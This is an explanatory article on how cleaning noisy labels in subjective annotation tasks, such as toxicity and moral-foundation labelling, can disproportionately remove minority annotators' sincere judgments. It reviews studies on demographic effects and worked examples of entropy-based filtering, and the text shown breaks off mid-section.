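# Protecting minority annotators' judgments when noisy labels are removed

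## How subjective labels are collected, combined and cleaned

AI systems that flag toxic comments, block harmful answers or sort text by its moral content learn largely from labels supplied by people, called annotators, who each judge items such as posts, images or conversations. Dataset builders combine the judgments on each item into one aggregated label, usually by majority vote. Before or after combining them, they often clean the data by dropping items, single judgments or whole annotators that look unreliable. Cleaning mostly removes mistakes when a question has a settled answer, but when the question concerns offence, harm or morality, it can also remove sincere answers, and the removed answers may come disproportionately from people of one background.

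In a corpus of about 35,000 tweets, trained annotators marked the moral concerns they saw, choosing among eleven labels such as harm, fairness, subversion and "non-moral". One user wrote "I couldn't be happier with arrests of those 6 officers" and asked who the thugs were now. The tweet was about the officers charged after Freddie Gray, a Black man, died in Baltimore in 2015 of a spinal injury he suffered in police custody. According to Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, the labels on this tweet depend on whether the annotator supports the police action. They inferred this from the text and did not compare the labels with the annotators' views on policing. If they are right, rereading the tweet would not resolve a disagreement over its labels.

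### From items to aggregated labels

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reviews 132 publications on annotation quality and divides annotation into four stages. First, a team designs the task by selecting items, writing instructions and choosing the answer format. Second, it recruits and trains annotators and collects their judgments. Third, it assesses quality. Fourth, it improves the data by collecting new judgments or filtering existing ones, or it settles on a final label for each item.

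Assessing label quality usually means measuring agreement between annotators, often with Krippendorff's alpha, α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance predicts. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) traces the familiar cut-offs (0.8 for reliable labels, below 0.667 for unreliable ones) and points out that they have no theoretical foundation.

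Subjective tasks can fall well short of them. Haber and colleagues (2023) had three annotators judge whether each of 15,000 comments contained an online attack. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as an example of thorough reporting. Although the annotators had to apply detailed guidelines instead of their own beliefs, all three agreed on only 49.4% of the comments, and Fleiss' kappa, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.314. A majority vote on such data overrules one of the three annotators on the other half of the comments, or about 17% of all judgments.

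So combining labels discards dissent before any cleaning starts. Klie and colleagues repeat an old warning that majority voting may drown out valid minority voices. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Prabhakaran and colleagues that aggregated labels agree disproportionately with white annotators, which is some evidence of whose voices these are.

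### Noise and variation

Label noise consists of judgments that are wrong by the annotator's own standard because of a slip, a misreading or lack of effort. When annotators differ but would stand by their judgments on reflection, the difference is label variation. Cleaning should remove the noise and keep the variation, but counting who chose which label does not distinguish them.

Mokhberian and colleagues present the arrests tweet alongside two others with high disagreement. One reports that Gray needed spinal surgery after a police beating and then died. Harm, cheating, betrayal and "non-moral" were each chosen by two annotators, and authority and subversion by one each. Several of these labels can be right at once, since the tweet describes both an injury and police conduct. The other tweet says only "no justice, no peace", and its labels included degradation and "non-moral". The researchers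 consider these two labels unrelated to the text, but someone who took the words as a stock chant might well defend "non-moral".

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the distinction a formal shape. In the model that machine learning normally assumes, the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t is

Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + εᵢⱼₜ,

where μⱼ is the item's single true label and ε is error. For subjective tasks they give each annotator a truth of their own, μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, in which δᵢⱼ stands for the stable difference between this annotator's reading of the item and the shared one. Other influences remain: the ambiguity of the item (βⱼ), the annotator's lasting habits, such as carelessness (ρᵢ), and passing lapses from fatigue or distraction (σᵢⱼₜ). Label variation corresponds to δ. A rule that counts every departure from μⱼ as error sweeps δ up with the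 rest.

Their invented example has two annotators, A and B, judge four remarks as offensive or not, twice each.

| Remark | First round (A / B) | Second round (A / B) | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're being ridiculous." | offensive / not | offensive / not | Each stands by the answer |
| "Oh, that's just perfect." | offensive / not | not / offensive | Neither can settle on an answer |
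| "Whatever you say, boss." | offensive / not | offensive / not | Both find sarcasm offensive, but B keeps missing it |
| "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard." | not / offensive | not / not | B slips once |

After the first round, all four remarks look alike, with one vote each way. A second round reveals B's slip and the remark that neither annotator can decide on. The first and third remarks still look the same, though one shows variation and the other noise. To tell them apart, someone has to ask the annotators whether they stand by their labels.

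VariErr is one of the few datasets whose builders asked annotators to review their own labels. Four annotators judged whether the second sentence followed from the first in 500 pairs, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, the same four reviewed the pooled labels and reasons under blinded conditions. Chew and colleagues analysed the results under two definitions of error. When error meant departing from the consensus label, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error. When it meant rejecting one's own earlier answer, ambiguous items had lower odds than the others (an odds ratio of 0.68), and the differences were almost entirely between annotators rather than between items. A cleaning rule based on consensus would therefore have flagged items whose annotators mostly stood by their answers. However, ambiguity was itself measured from the pattern of labels, which helps to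 explain the ninefold figure, and four people judging logical inference are a small base for conclusions about toxicity.

Some label noise is still real. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of the field, cites work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks, although some of those reversals may have been changes of mind. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis by Zhang and colleagues of two preference datasets, in which people choose between answers from a chatbot. More than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and the analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. Dropping every disputed example from such data would therefore remove at least three legitimate disputes for each mistake.

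Teams could measure annotators' consistency directly by giving them the same item again later, but they hardly ever do. Harvey and colleagues cite a count by Abercrombie and colleagues in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research reported such a check. One researcher whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed said of the idea, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

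### Minority groups and minority opinions

Here, a minority group is a demographic group that makes up a small share of the annotators. A minority opinion is a judgment that differs from most others on the same item, whichever group the annotator belongs to.

Suppose that eight white annotators and two Black annotators judge the arrests tweet. Seven of the white annotators and one of the Black annotators choose "fairness", and the other two people choose "subversion". The Black annotator who chose "fairness" belongs to the minority group but holds the majority opinion, and the reverse is true of the white annotator who chose "subversion". A cleaning rule that takes no account of race then drops the two "subversion" judgments. The removal rate, meaning the share of a group's judgments or annotators that a rule drops, is 50% for the Black annotators (one of two) and 12.5% for the white annotators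 (one of eight). If both dissenters had been white, the rate for the Black annotators would have been zero. Whether a rule based on disagreement removes a larger share of a minority group's judgments therefore depends on how often its members dissent, which can only be learned from data.

Dissenting annotators can be mistaken for biased ones. Fleisig and colleagues trace this mistake to two meanings of "bias". A label far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but the annotator who gave it may know more than the others about the community concerned, in which case the average label may be the prejudiced one. They quote an interview study by Kapania and colleagues in which practitioners were "unable to distinguish minority opinions from 'noise'". Another mistake is to assume that members of a group all judge alike. Xu and Jurgens caution that group identity does not uniformly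 predict how an individual will judge, so keeping a group's members in the data does not guarantee that any particular view survives.

### Removing items, judgments or annotators

Every cleaning rule uses a removal criterion, which consists of a score and a threshold for removal. The score can apply to an item, a judgment or an annotator, and this choice determines what the dataset loses. If the same ten people each judge 100 items, the dataset contains 1,000 judgments.

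Dropping an item removes ten judgments, one from each person. Each group's share of the judgments stays exactly the same, so this option appears the most even-handed. But if the disputed items cluster around a subject such as policing or one community's dialect, the model trained on the remaining items has fewer examples of that subject. Klie and colleagues advise teams to find out why annotators disagree before filtering on agreement, and warn that filtering can reduce diversity.

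Dropping a single judgment keeps the item and its other nine answers. Mokhberian and colleagues, who tested removing both items and individual judgments, note that removing judgments raises agreement on the remaining items. Part of this increase is automatic, because removing outliers makes the annotators look more unanimous than they were.

Dropping an annotator removes 100 judgments, including those that matched everyone else's. Dropping one of the two Black annotators cuts their group's share of the data from 20% to 11%. A team may have good reason to drop someone, because a person who clicks at random adds noise to every item they label. But each removal takes away a larger share of a small group's data than of a large group's.

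The effect of removing judgments also depends on how the team uses the labels. When a dataset keeps only the majority label, deleting a judgment that lost the vote does not change that label. Removal changes the label when it turns a majority into a tie or a minority, which happens most easily with three or five annotators per item. Removal matters more when researchers train on individual judgments or release them, because the deleted answers were the only record of the dissenting view.

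Subjective tasks have no single right answer, but teams filter their labels with a criterion designed for tasks that do. The annotators whose judgments it removes may share a background.

### What dataset builders do and report

In late 2025 Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers in North America who had worked on annotation projects, nine of them as managers. Seven had calculated agreement between annotators. Several said that high agreement does not imply correct labels, but they felt they had to reach it for others to accept their data as valid. Three believed that items in their own projects were truly ambiguous but still needed a single label for later use. The interviews suggest that researchers can pursue high agreement even when they know its limits, but the sample was small and chosen for its range of opinion, so it is weak evidence of how common such views are.

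Harvey and colleagues propose choosing a remedy based on the cause of disagreement. They recommend filtering annotators who fail to follow instructions or who do not belong to the population a task calls for. For disagreement that comes from values and beliefs, they recommend clearer instructions or a better set of labels, and do not list filtering as a remedy. They cite a study by Zhang and colleagues of managers who instead treated all low-agreement labels as errors, rejected the work of large numbers of annotators and declined to pay for it.

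The broadest figures come from the audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, who used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. The table gives the share of tasks for which papers reported each practice or attribute.

| Reported in the paper | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering after collection | 28.1% | 23.9% |
| Majority vote to resolve disagreement | 14.1% | 12.0% |
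| No method of resolving disagreement | 77.4% | 75.6% |
| Annotators' gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Annotators' age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Annotators' political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

These rates measure how often papers report each practice, and the practices themselves may be more common. The sample also favours papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract, so the researchers warn against reading the rates as estimates for the whole field. The rate for filtering is among the less reliable. When two people coded the same papers, their agreement on filtering was low (α = 0.19), though the model matched the final, agreed coding better (0.60). The filtering category also combines the removal of items, judgments and annotators.

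An older audit by Klie and colleagues reports some of these separately. Among papers that introduced text datasets with human annotation, 13% reported removing annotators and 9% reported filtering by agreement. Of the papers where combining labels applied, 34% used majority voting and another 46% left the method unclear. The majority voting figure is much higher than in the newer audit, which counts every annotation task.

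When crowdworkers supply the labels, cleaning is at least as common for subjective topics, where label variation should be greatest, as for other topics. Among tasks that used crowdworkers, Kunilovskaya and colleagues found filtering or validation after collection in 72% of those on subjective and social language, such as hate speech and stance, and in 62.5% of the rest. The higher figure may reflect sensible caution, because crowdwork attracts careless labelling.

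For most of these datasets, nobody outside the team can check whom the cleaning removed. In the later period, papers reported filtering for 454 tasks and annotators' gender for 157. Even if all 157 were among the filtered tasks, the other 297, about two in three, would lack the gender data needed to compare removal rates between women and men. The audit has no figure for race because race was not on its list of attributes.

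## How demographics and life experience shift judgments, and by how much

When outsiders can't check which annotators a team removed during cleaning, the next best guide is research on how judgments differ between groups. Studies that compare group averages repeatedly find differences by race, age, religion, politics and experience of harassment. But predicting one person's answers from these attributes and the text is only slightly more accurate than using the text alone. Both results can be true because a wide gap between two groups may account for very little of the variation between individuals. This limits what a dataset builder can protect by keeping every group in the data.

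### Beliefs, identity and the kind of post

For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) ran two studies with annotators in the United States. In the larger one, 641 people rated how offensive and how racist they found the same 15 posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five used African American English (a family of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swearwords but neither of these features. The annotators then answered questions about their identity, politics and attitudes, including items from a standard scale of racist beliefs that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

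On the anti-Black posts, annotators' beliefs predicted their ratings far better than race did. An annotator's average offensiveness rating correlated at −0.51 with their racist-beliefs score, −0.37 with conservative politics, and 0.45 with the belief that hate speech harms its targets. The racist-beliefs score therefore accounts for about 26% of the variance in annotators' averages (the square of the correlation). Black annotators gave these posts a mean of 3.85 out of 5 and white annotators 3.59, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. In a sample that was 13% Black, this gap accounts for about 1% of the variance.

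Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how they rated posts in African American English, although Sap and colleagues had expected a difference. Conservatives tended to rate these posts as slightly more racist than liberals did. This tendency was barely detectable in the first study and clearer in the second, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. It was strongest on posts containing a form of the n-word that many Black speakers have reclaimed. Because conservatives were harsher than liberals towards these posts but more lenient towards another kind, their average ratings over a mixture of both could look much like everyone else's.

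These correlations use each annotator's average over five posts, which smooths out reactions to any one post. Correlations with single judgments, which are what a cleaning rule drops, would be weaker.

Larimore and colleagues (2021) also found that the effect of an annotator's race depended on the content. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, cite the study as showing that race interacted with racially charged words and with topics such as police brutality. They also point out that its regression did not account for some annotators being stricter than others overall, an omission that matters for several of the results below.

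### Group differences in larger and more representative samples

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate 20 comments each, drawn from 107,620 comments on Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment. The researchers modelled how often a person called a comment at least "moderately toxic", holding that person's other recorded attributes constant. They report odds ratios, which the last column of the table converts into percentages for a hypothetical comparison group that flags 30% of comments.

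| Attribute | Comparison group | Odds ratio | Share flagged, if the comparison group flags 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 | 44% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 39% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 36% |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 | 35% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Non-minority | 1.13 | 33% |
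| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 | 25% |

Men and women did not differ significantly, and neither did conservatives and liberals. Conservatives may be harsher on some comments and more lenient on others, which would explain why politics made no significant difference here despite its strong effects on judgments of anti-Black posts. Kumar and colleagues did not test that explanation.

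The small figure for racial minorities may also hide differences, because it combines several groups. Pei and Jurgens (2023) analyzed the groups separately in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* They built POPQUORN, a dataset whose annotators matched the US population by sex, age and race. For one part of it, 262 people rated 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness from 1 to 5. Compared with Asian annotators rating the same comment, Black annotators gave scores 0.18 points higher, white annotators 0.10 lower and Hispanic annotators 0.41 lower. People aged 60 to 64 gave scores 0.31 points higher than the youngest group. Scores did not differ significantly between men and women or by education.

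Another 506 people rated how polite they found 3,718 emails, and here education did matter. Annotators with a college degree rated the same email 0.15 points less polite than those with only a high school diploma. Black annotators rated emails 0.19 points more polite than Asian annotators did. A group that finds comments more offensive and emails more polite is hard to call stricter or more lenient in general. Another possible explanation is that some groups choose higher numbers on a five-point scale. The 60-to-64 group also gave higher ratings on both tasks.

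A more serious doubt concerns the number of people. Pei and Jurgens gave each comment its own baseline in their regression but did not do the same for each annotator. Someone who is strict tends to be strict on all 50 comments they rate, so 50 ratings from one person say less about that person's group than 50 ratings from 50 people. When each of them gives m ratings, the variance of a group's average grows by a factor of about

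1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the share of the remaining variation that comes from stable differences between people. With m = 50 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the factor is 5.9 and standard errors grow about 2.4 times. The coefficient for Black annotators was 4.1 standard errors from zero in the published regression. Under this rough correction it would be 1.7, short of the usual threshold of about 2. When Maurer and colleagues reanalysed the offensiveness ratings with a baseline for every annotator, no demographic attribute had a clear effect by itself, and they suggest that the added baselines may be the reason. The POPQUORN gaps are still the best estimates for that sample, but they could owe a good deal to which 262 people took part.

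In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests that people might make of a chatbot, on a scale from 0 to 100. They chose requests likely to divide opinion. The two strongest predictors of higher ratings were having experienced more online toxicity and using social media more often. Annotators who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ratings. Race, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion were not selected for the model as predictors on their own.

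All the annotators' traits together explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. In a separate model, features of the requests explained 27.3%. Li and colleagues argue that the 2.3% is low by design, since most of the variation lies between requests, where annotators' traits could not explain it. This is a fair point, but even after setting aside the 27.3%, traits explain only about 3% of the remaining variation, or about 9% in combination. The trait model also lacked a baseline for each annotator, so the evidence on toxicity experience is effectively a comparison among 100 people.

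### How experience reaches the label

Sometimes only one annotator knows what a phrase means. Xu and Jurgens cite work by Patton and colleagues in which people from the community concerned labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. Similarly, most readers can miss a coded insult that members of the targeted group recognise at once. In such cases the majority's labels may be the noise, because those annotators might well change their answers if they learned what the phrase meant.

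Having been a target of abuse may change how seriously annotators take an insult, even a plain one that they fully understand. Kumar and colleagues suggest that former targets empathise with the person under attack, and that people who have only witnessed abuse compare new comments with worse ones they have seen, but they tested neither idea. They also asked about both experiences after the rating task, so people who had just called many comments toxic may have been more likely to recall having been a target. If having been a target does affect ratings, it would explain part of the difference between groups, since adults under 35 reported more harassment than older ones. It would not explain all of it, because LGBTQ+ annotators had higher odds of flagging a comment even in a model that controlled for having been a target.

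People can also agree on what a word means and set different thresholds for it. In their reanalysis of POPQUORN, Maurer and colleagues found that hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. In D3CODE, a dataset with annotators from several countries, their results suggest that women rated comments containing slurs related to prostitution as more toxic than men did. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Goyal and colleagues that LGBTQ people and members of some other groups tend to find attacks on their own group more toxic. All three effects depend on the text being rated.

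Political and religious commitments affect what a person thinks the label is for. In the study by Sap and colleagues, annotators who believed that even hateful speech should be unrestricted rated anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.47). Those who valued tradition found swearing more offensive (0.25). For religious annotators in the study by Kumar and colleagues, the increase was largest for profanity and threats. About 31% of the annotators in that study called religion very important and 32% called it unimportant, so the largest odds ratio in the table compares two groups of nearly equal size. Background can therefore shift judgments even when no minority group is involved.

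### Annotators' moral values

Some of the firmest results concern moral values. D3CODE's creators, Davani and colleagues, gave annotators a moral foundations questionnaire, which measures how much weight a person places on concerns such as care for the vulnerable, equality and purity. Maurer and colleagues split the dataset's 4,309 annotators into two random halves and fitted the same model to each. The weight placed on care was the only personal characteristic that predicted toxicity ratings by itself in both halves; country, age and gender did not. Xu and Jurgens cite a related finding by Davani and colleagues that moral values influenced judgments of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did.

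Li and colleagues also measured annotators' values, condensing 21 psychological scores into three broad dimensions. Annotators who leaned towards authority and power, rather than universalism and benevolence, reacted more strongly to sexual content and less strongly to unfairness and harm to children. These effects were statistically significant but tiny.

All of these studies relate a person's values to judgments of offence or harm. To assign a moral label, such as "fairness" or "subversion" on the tweet about the arrested officers, an annotator instead has to decide which moral concern the text expresses. Someone who cares deeply about authority might notice subversion more readily, or might be just as able as anyone else to see that a writer objects to authority. It is reasonable to infer from judgments of offence that moral labels also shift with the annotator's values, but none of the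 studies above tested this by comparing annotators' own moral foundations with the foundations they mark in the same texts.

### Predicting one person from a group average

Social scientists call the mistake of inferring what an individual thinks from their group's average the ecological fallacy. Orlikowski and colleagues illustrate it with an earlier finding that white annotators are, on average, more likely to label African American English as toxic. This doesn't mean that any particular white annotator will do so.

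In the same 2023 paper, they tested how much group membership helps to predict individual judgments. They used 111,780 toxicity judgments by 5,002 of the annotators in the data from Kumar and colleagues to train a language model with a separate output layer for each annotator. They then added layers shared by everyone in a demographic group, so that the model could learn, for instance, how women tend to judge. As a control, they shuffled the annotators among the groups, keeping group sizes the same. If real groups carried extra information, the model with real groups should have predicted judgments better than the one with shuffled groups.

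Adding layers for annotators' demographic groups did not significantly improve the model's predictions of their judgments. For women, the model scored 62.2 out of 100 without group layers, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled ones. The score, macro-F1, counts toxic and non-toxic judgments equally. None of the differences was statistically significant, whether Orlikowski and colleagues grouped people by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. However, the model had already been trained on other judgments by the same people, about 22 per annotator before the researchers set some aside for testing. The experiment therefore shows that a group label adds little to a record of someone's past answers, but not how much it would help without that record.

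Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) addressed that case in *Beyond Demographics*. They combined five datasets, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, conversational safety and sentiment, with 147,297 judgments by 2,614 people. They trained a larger language model, Llama 3 8B, on the text alone, on the text plus the annotator's age, gender, race and education, and on the text plus an arbitrary identification number for each annotator. Adding demographics improved predictions of how annotators seen in training would judge new texts. Adding the identification number instead improved them much more, and using both was not substantially better than using the number without demographics.

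When the models were then tested on people who had not appeared in the training data, demographics gave almost no advantage over the text alone. The earlier gain had come mainly from annotators whose combination of attributes was unique in the data. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, her profile identifies her as well as an ID number would, and the model can use it to learn her personal habits without needing to learn anything about Hispanic women.

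Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) present evidence on the other side in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*. They argue that single attributes are too coarse and that a separate layer for each annotator has too few examples to learn from. They encoded seven or eight attributes at once and trained their model to place people who label alike close together. Its F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.73 for predicting individual hate speech labels, compared with 0.61 for a model with separate annotator layers and no demographics. For toxicity, the scores were 0.65 and 0.54.

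These gains are large, but they do not show whether demographics predict the judgments of people absent from the training data. Zhang and Çöltekin split their data by text, so the same people could appear in training and testing. In the hate speech data, 2,315 of 2,316 annotators appear in the training set, and a combination of seven attributes will often be unique to one person. The model may have learned to recognise individuals, as in the 2025 experiment. This explanation is less complete for the toxicity data, where about a third of the test annotators were new, though the overall score combines them with familiar ones. The comparison also lacks a text-only model trained on individual judgments with one shared output, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from demographics and how much from dropping the separate layers.

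### How much of the variation belongs to groups

Prediction tests depend on the model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, also measured the variation itself. They analysed POPQUORN, D3CODE and DICES, a set of chatbot conversations that many people rated for safety, and divided the judgment of annotator i on item j into three parts:

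yᵢⱼ = cⱼ + dⱼ(zᵢ) + eᵢⱼ.

Here cⱼ is how people in general judge the item, dⱼ(zᵢ) is the shift associated with the annotator's demographic profile zᵢ, and eᵢⱼ is everything else about that person and occasion, so eᵢⱼ includes sincere individual views as well as slips.

Among judgments of the same item, no single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 1.7% in DICES. Any two annotators agreed on 63% to 71% of judgments, depending on the dataset, and sharing a demographic group raised agreement by at most 3.1 percentage points. Combinations of attributes might explain more of the variation, as they did in the study by Li and colleagues.

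Wang and colleagues then asked why some earlier studies had found demographics useful for prediction and others had not. Averaging the judgments of n people reduces the variance of the leftover part from σ² to σ²/n but leaves a shift shared by the whole group unchanged. A model that has learned the shift will therefore look hardly better on single judgments but clearly better on averages. Across the language models they prompted without further training, demographic profiles left accuracy on individual judgments almost unchanged (0.587 without profiles, 0.589 with them). But the squared error of the estimated group averages fell from 0.263 to 0.230, and that of averages over all annotators fell from 0.191 to 0.132.

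Some of that improvement may simply come from more varied answers. A model that sees only the post tends to give the same answer for every annotator, so its estimated average tends towards all or none. With profiles, its answers can vary, which brings the average closer to the middle and can reduce the error even if the model changes its answers for the wrong people. The variance argument still holds because it does not depend on any particular model.

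Maurer and colleagues fitted their model to three random subsets of the ratings from Kumar and colleagues and checked which predictors had a 90% credible interval that excluded zero in all three. No demographic attribute met this criterion by itself. The only annotator characteristics that did were whether the annotator was fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed.

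This is weaker evidence than it seems that attitudes matter and demographics do not. Both of the surviving attitudes concern the comment that the annotator had just rated. Someone who finds a comment toxic will usually want it removed, so these answers nearly repeat the judgment and do little to explain it. Demographics may also have dropped out because the method pushes small and uncertain effects towards zero and each model used only a fraction of the data.

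Maurer and colleagues found that age and ideology affected ratings in a hate speech dataset when considered together, though neither had a clear effect alone. Older conservatives tended to give lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals tended to give higher ratings than younger liberals. Averaging across ideologies would hide these opposite effects of age. In D3CODE, however, only about half of the effects they found in one random half of the annotators also appeared in the other half.

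Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, tried to separate disagreement due to group differences from other disagreement. They measured polarization, where ratings cluster around two or more separate answers. Their measure is 0 when a comment's ratings form a single peak, and rises towards 1 as a second peak approaches the height of the first. For each comment, they searched for the group of at least three annotators with the least polarized ratings, regardless of what those annotators had in common. They call any polarization left in that group "inherent", because no grouping of the available annotators removes it.

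Inherent polarization was common in the Kumar and Sap data, which have five or six ratings per comment, but absent in DICES, which has 70 or more per conversation. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos conclude that small sets of annotators may lack the people who would explain a disagreement. The difference is also partly arithmetic. If five people answer 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, any three of their answers leave a gap in the scale, whereas among 70 people choosing from a handful of answers, some three will always agree exactly. The result shows that five ratings are too few to attribute a split to anyone, but it doesn't rule out a social cause.

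For the remainder they propose a score that compares a real group with random groups of the same size:

score = (P_group − P_random) / (1 − P_random),

where P_group is the average polarization within the group and P_random the average within the random ones. In the data from Kumar and colleagues, the score was 0.53 for transgender annotators, though on only 31 cases, 0.21 for Black annotators and 0.03 for people who had been targets of toxic content. All three differed significantly from chance.

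The meaning of a positive score is less clear. By the formula, it means that the group's members are more divided among themselves than a random group would be, but Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos interpret it as a sign that the group disagrees with everyone else. For Black annotators, the sign also differed between the two parts of DICES (−0.04 and 0.09). The scores are evidence that race and gender identity are related to how ratings split, but they cannot show whether a group is united against the others or divided itself, which someone trying to preserve the group's view would need to know.

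### Large gaps that explain little

To see how these findings fit together, suppose that 100 people judge whether a comment is offensive, and that 10 of them belong to a minority group.

| | Offensive | Not offensive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority group | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Everyone else | 36 | 54 | 90 |
| All annotators | 42 | 58 | 100 |

Most of the minority group finds the comment offensive and most other people do not, with a gap of 20 percentage points between the groups. Yet group membership explains only about 1.5% of the variation in judgments, less than the highest figure Wang and colleagues report across their three datasets. Guessing "not offensive" for every annotator would be right 58% of the time, and using each annotator's group to guess would raise that to only 60%.

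A criterion that removes every judgment that differs from the majority would remove 60% of the minority group's judgments and 40% of everyone else's. A group can therefore lose judgments at one and a half times the rate of others even when demographics explain almost none of the variation. The share of variation explained is a poor guide to this risk, partly because it depends on the size of the group. With the same gap but two equally large groups, membership would explain 4% of the variation.

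Gaps that occur on only a few items are even easier to miss. Suppose that on one comment in ten, 80% of the minority group and 30% of everyone else see an insult, and that the groups agree on the rest. Group membership then explains about 10% of the variation on those comments, but only about 1% on average across the dataset. Sap and colleagues, Larimore and colleagues, and Maurer and colleagues all found effects that depended on the content, so it is plausible that gaps are concentrated in a few items. The low overall percentages are consistent with this but do not prove it.

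Five annotators per comment are too few to reveal such a gap on a single comment, so a researcher must combine many comments and choose them carefully. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos use simulated ratings to show that if two groups disagree in one direction on one comment and in the opposite direction on another, combining the comments hides the disagreement. Conservatives' ratings of anti-Black posts and of African American English come close to a real example of this.

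### What demographic protection can and cannot preserve

Cleaning can remove minority groups' labels at a higher rate, and measures such as keeping each group's share of the data fixed address that risk. As the example shows, these measures can be justified even when demographics predict individual judgments poorly. The evidence for average differences by race, age, LGBTQ+ identity and religion is strong enough that a team should not assume equal removal rates, though the size of most gaps remains uncertain.

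But such measures protect opinions only indirectly, by protecting people of a certain background. In the example, 36 of the 42 people who found the comment offensive belong to the majority group, and a rule that shields only the minority group leaves their judgments open to removal. Of the 10 judgments the rule does shield, 4 agree with the majority opinion. If a team removed three of the minority group's six dissenters and replaced them with randomly chosen members of the same group, it would restore the group's size but, on average, only about two of the three lost opinions.

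One or two members therefore cannot represent a group. A team also should not have a language model guess how missing members would have answered. In a 2025 experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues, a model trained on thousands of real judgments predicted the judgments of people it had not seen almost no better when given their demographics. Judgments from several members are harder to replace than the group's share of the total suggests. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that their estimates of polarization improved little beyond 20 annotators per item, which is far more than most datasets have. Even 20 annotators would include only two from a group that makes up a tenth of the sample.

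The demographics usually recorded may also define the wrong groups. Experience of harassment, religious commitment, attitudes to free speech and concern for the vulnerable each predicted judgments in at least one of these studies, sometimes where race or gender did not. A team that balances its data by race and gender alone could still lose most of the annotators who have been targets of abuse. Sap and colleagues recommend that dataset builders collect and report such attitudes. Their second study measured each attitude with a single question to keep the burden low.

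Because the differences vary with the text, a team can learn more from removal rates for each kind of item than from one rate for the whole dataset. Maurer and colleagues suggest dividing the annotation budget by kind of item too. They would seek judgments from many women of different backgrounds on comments that contain slurs against women, and accept fewer annotators on comments that nobody disputes.

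## Removing items and single labels that look noisy

Researchers use entropy, silhouette coefficients and model confidence to find noisy labels. None of these scores uses information about who the annotators are, but removing labels based on them can still discard one group's sincere answers more often than another's. A small group that reads certain texts differently produces the same patterns as careless annotators: split votes, labels that are unusual for the kind of text, and answers that are hard for a model to predict.

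### Entropy and disputed items

Entropy measures how widely the labels on an item are spread. If cⱼ annotators chose label j, that label's share of all the choices is pⱼ = cⱼ / Σₖ cₖ, and the item's entropy is

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ.

Entropy is 0 when everyone chose the same single label. With natural logarithms, it is 0.50 when five annotators split four to one and 0.67 when they split three to two. Mokhberian and colleagues rank all items by entropy and remove a set percentage with the highest scores.

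When annotators may choose several labels, high entropy does not always mean disagreement. If five people all mark a tweet as expressing both harm and cheating, they agree completely, yet H is log 2, or 0.69, slightly higher than for a three-to-two split. The tweet about Freddie Gray's spinal injury scores 1.75 partly for the same reason.

Low entropy can also be misleading. Suppose a minority group makes up 20% of the annotator pool, and all its members find certain jokes offensive but nobody else does. If five annotators drawn at random judge each joke, the chance that none of them belongs to the group is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

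| Minority annotators among the five | Chance | Entropy | Aggregated label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.8% | 0 | Not offensive |
| 1 | 41.0% | 0.50 | Not offensive |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.67 | Not offensive |
| 3 | 5.1% | 0.67 | Offensive |
| 4 | 0.6% | 0.50 | Offensive |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0 | Offensive |

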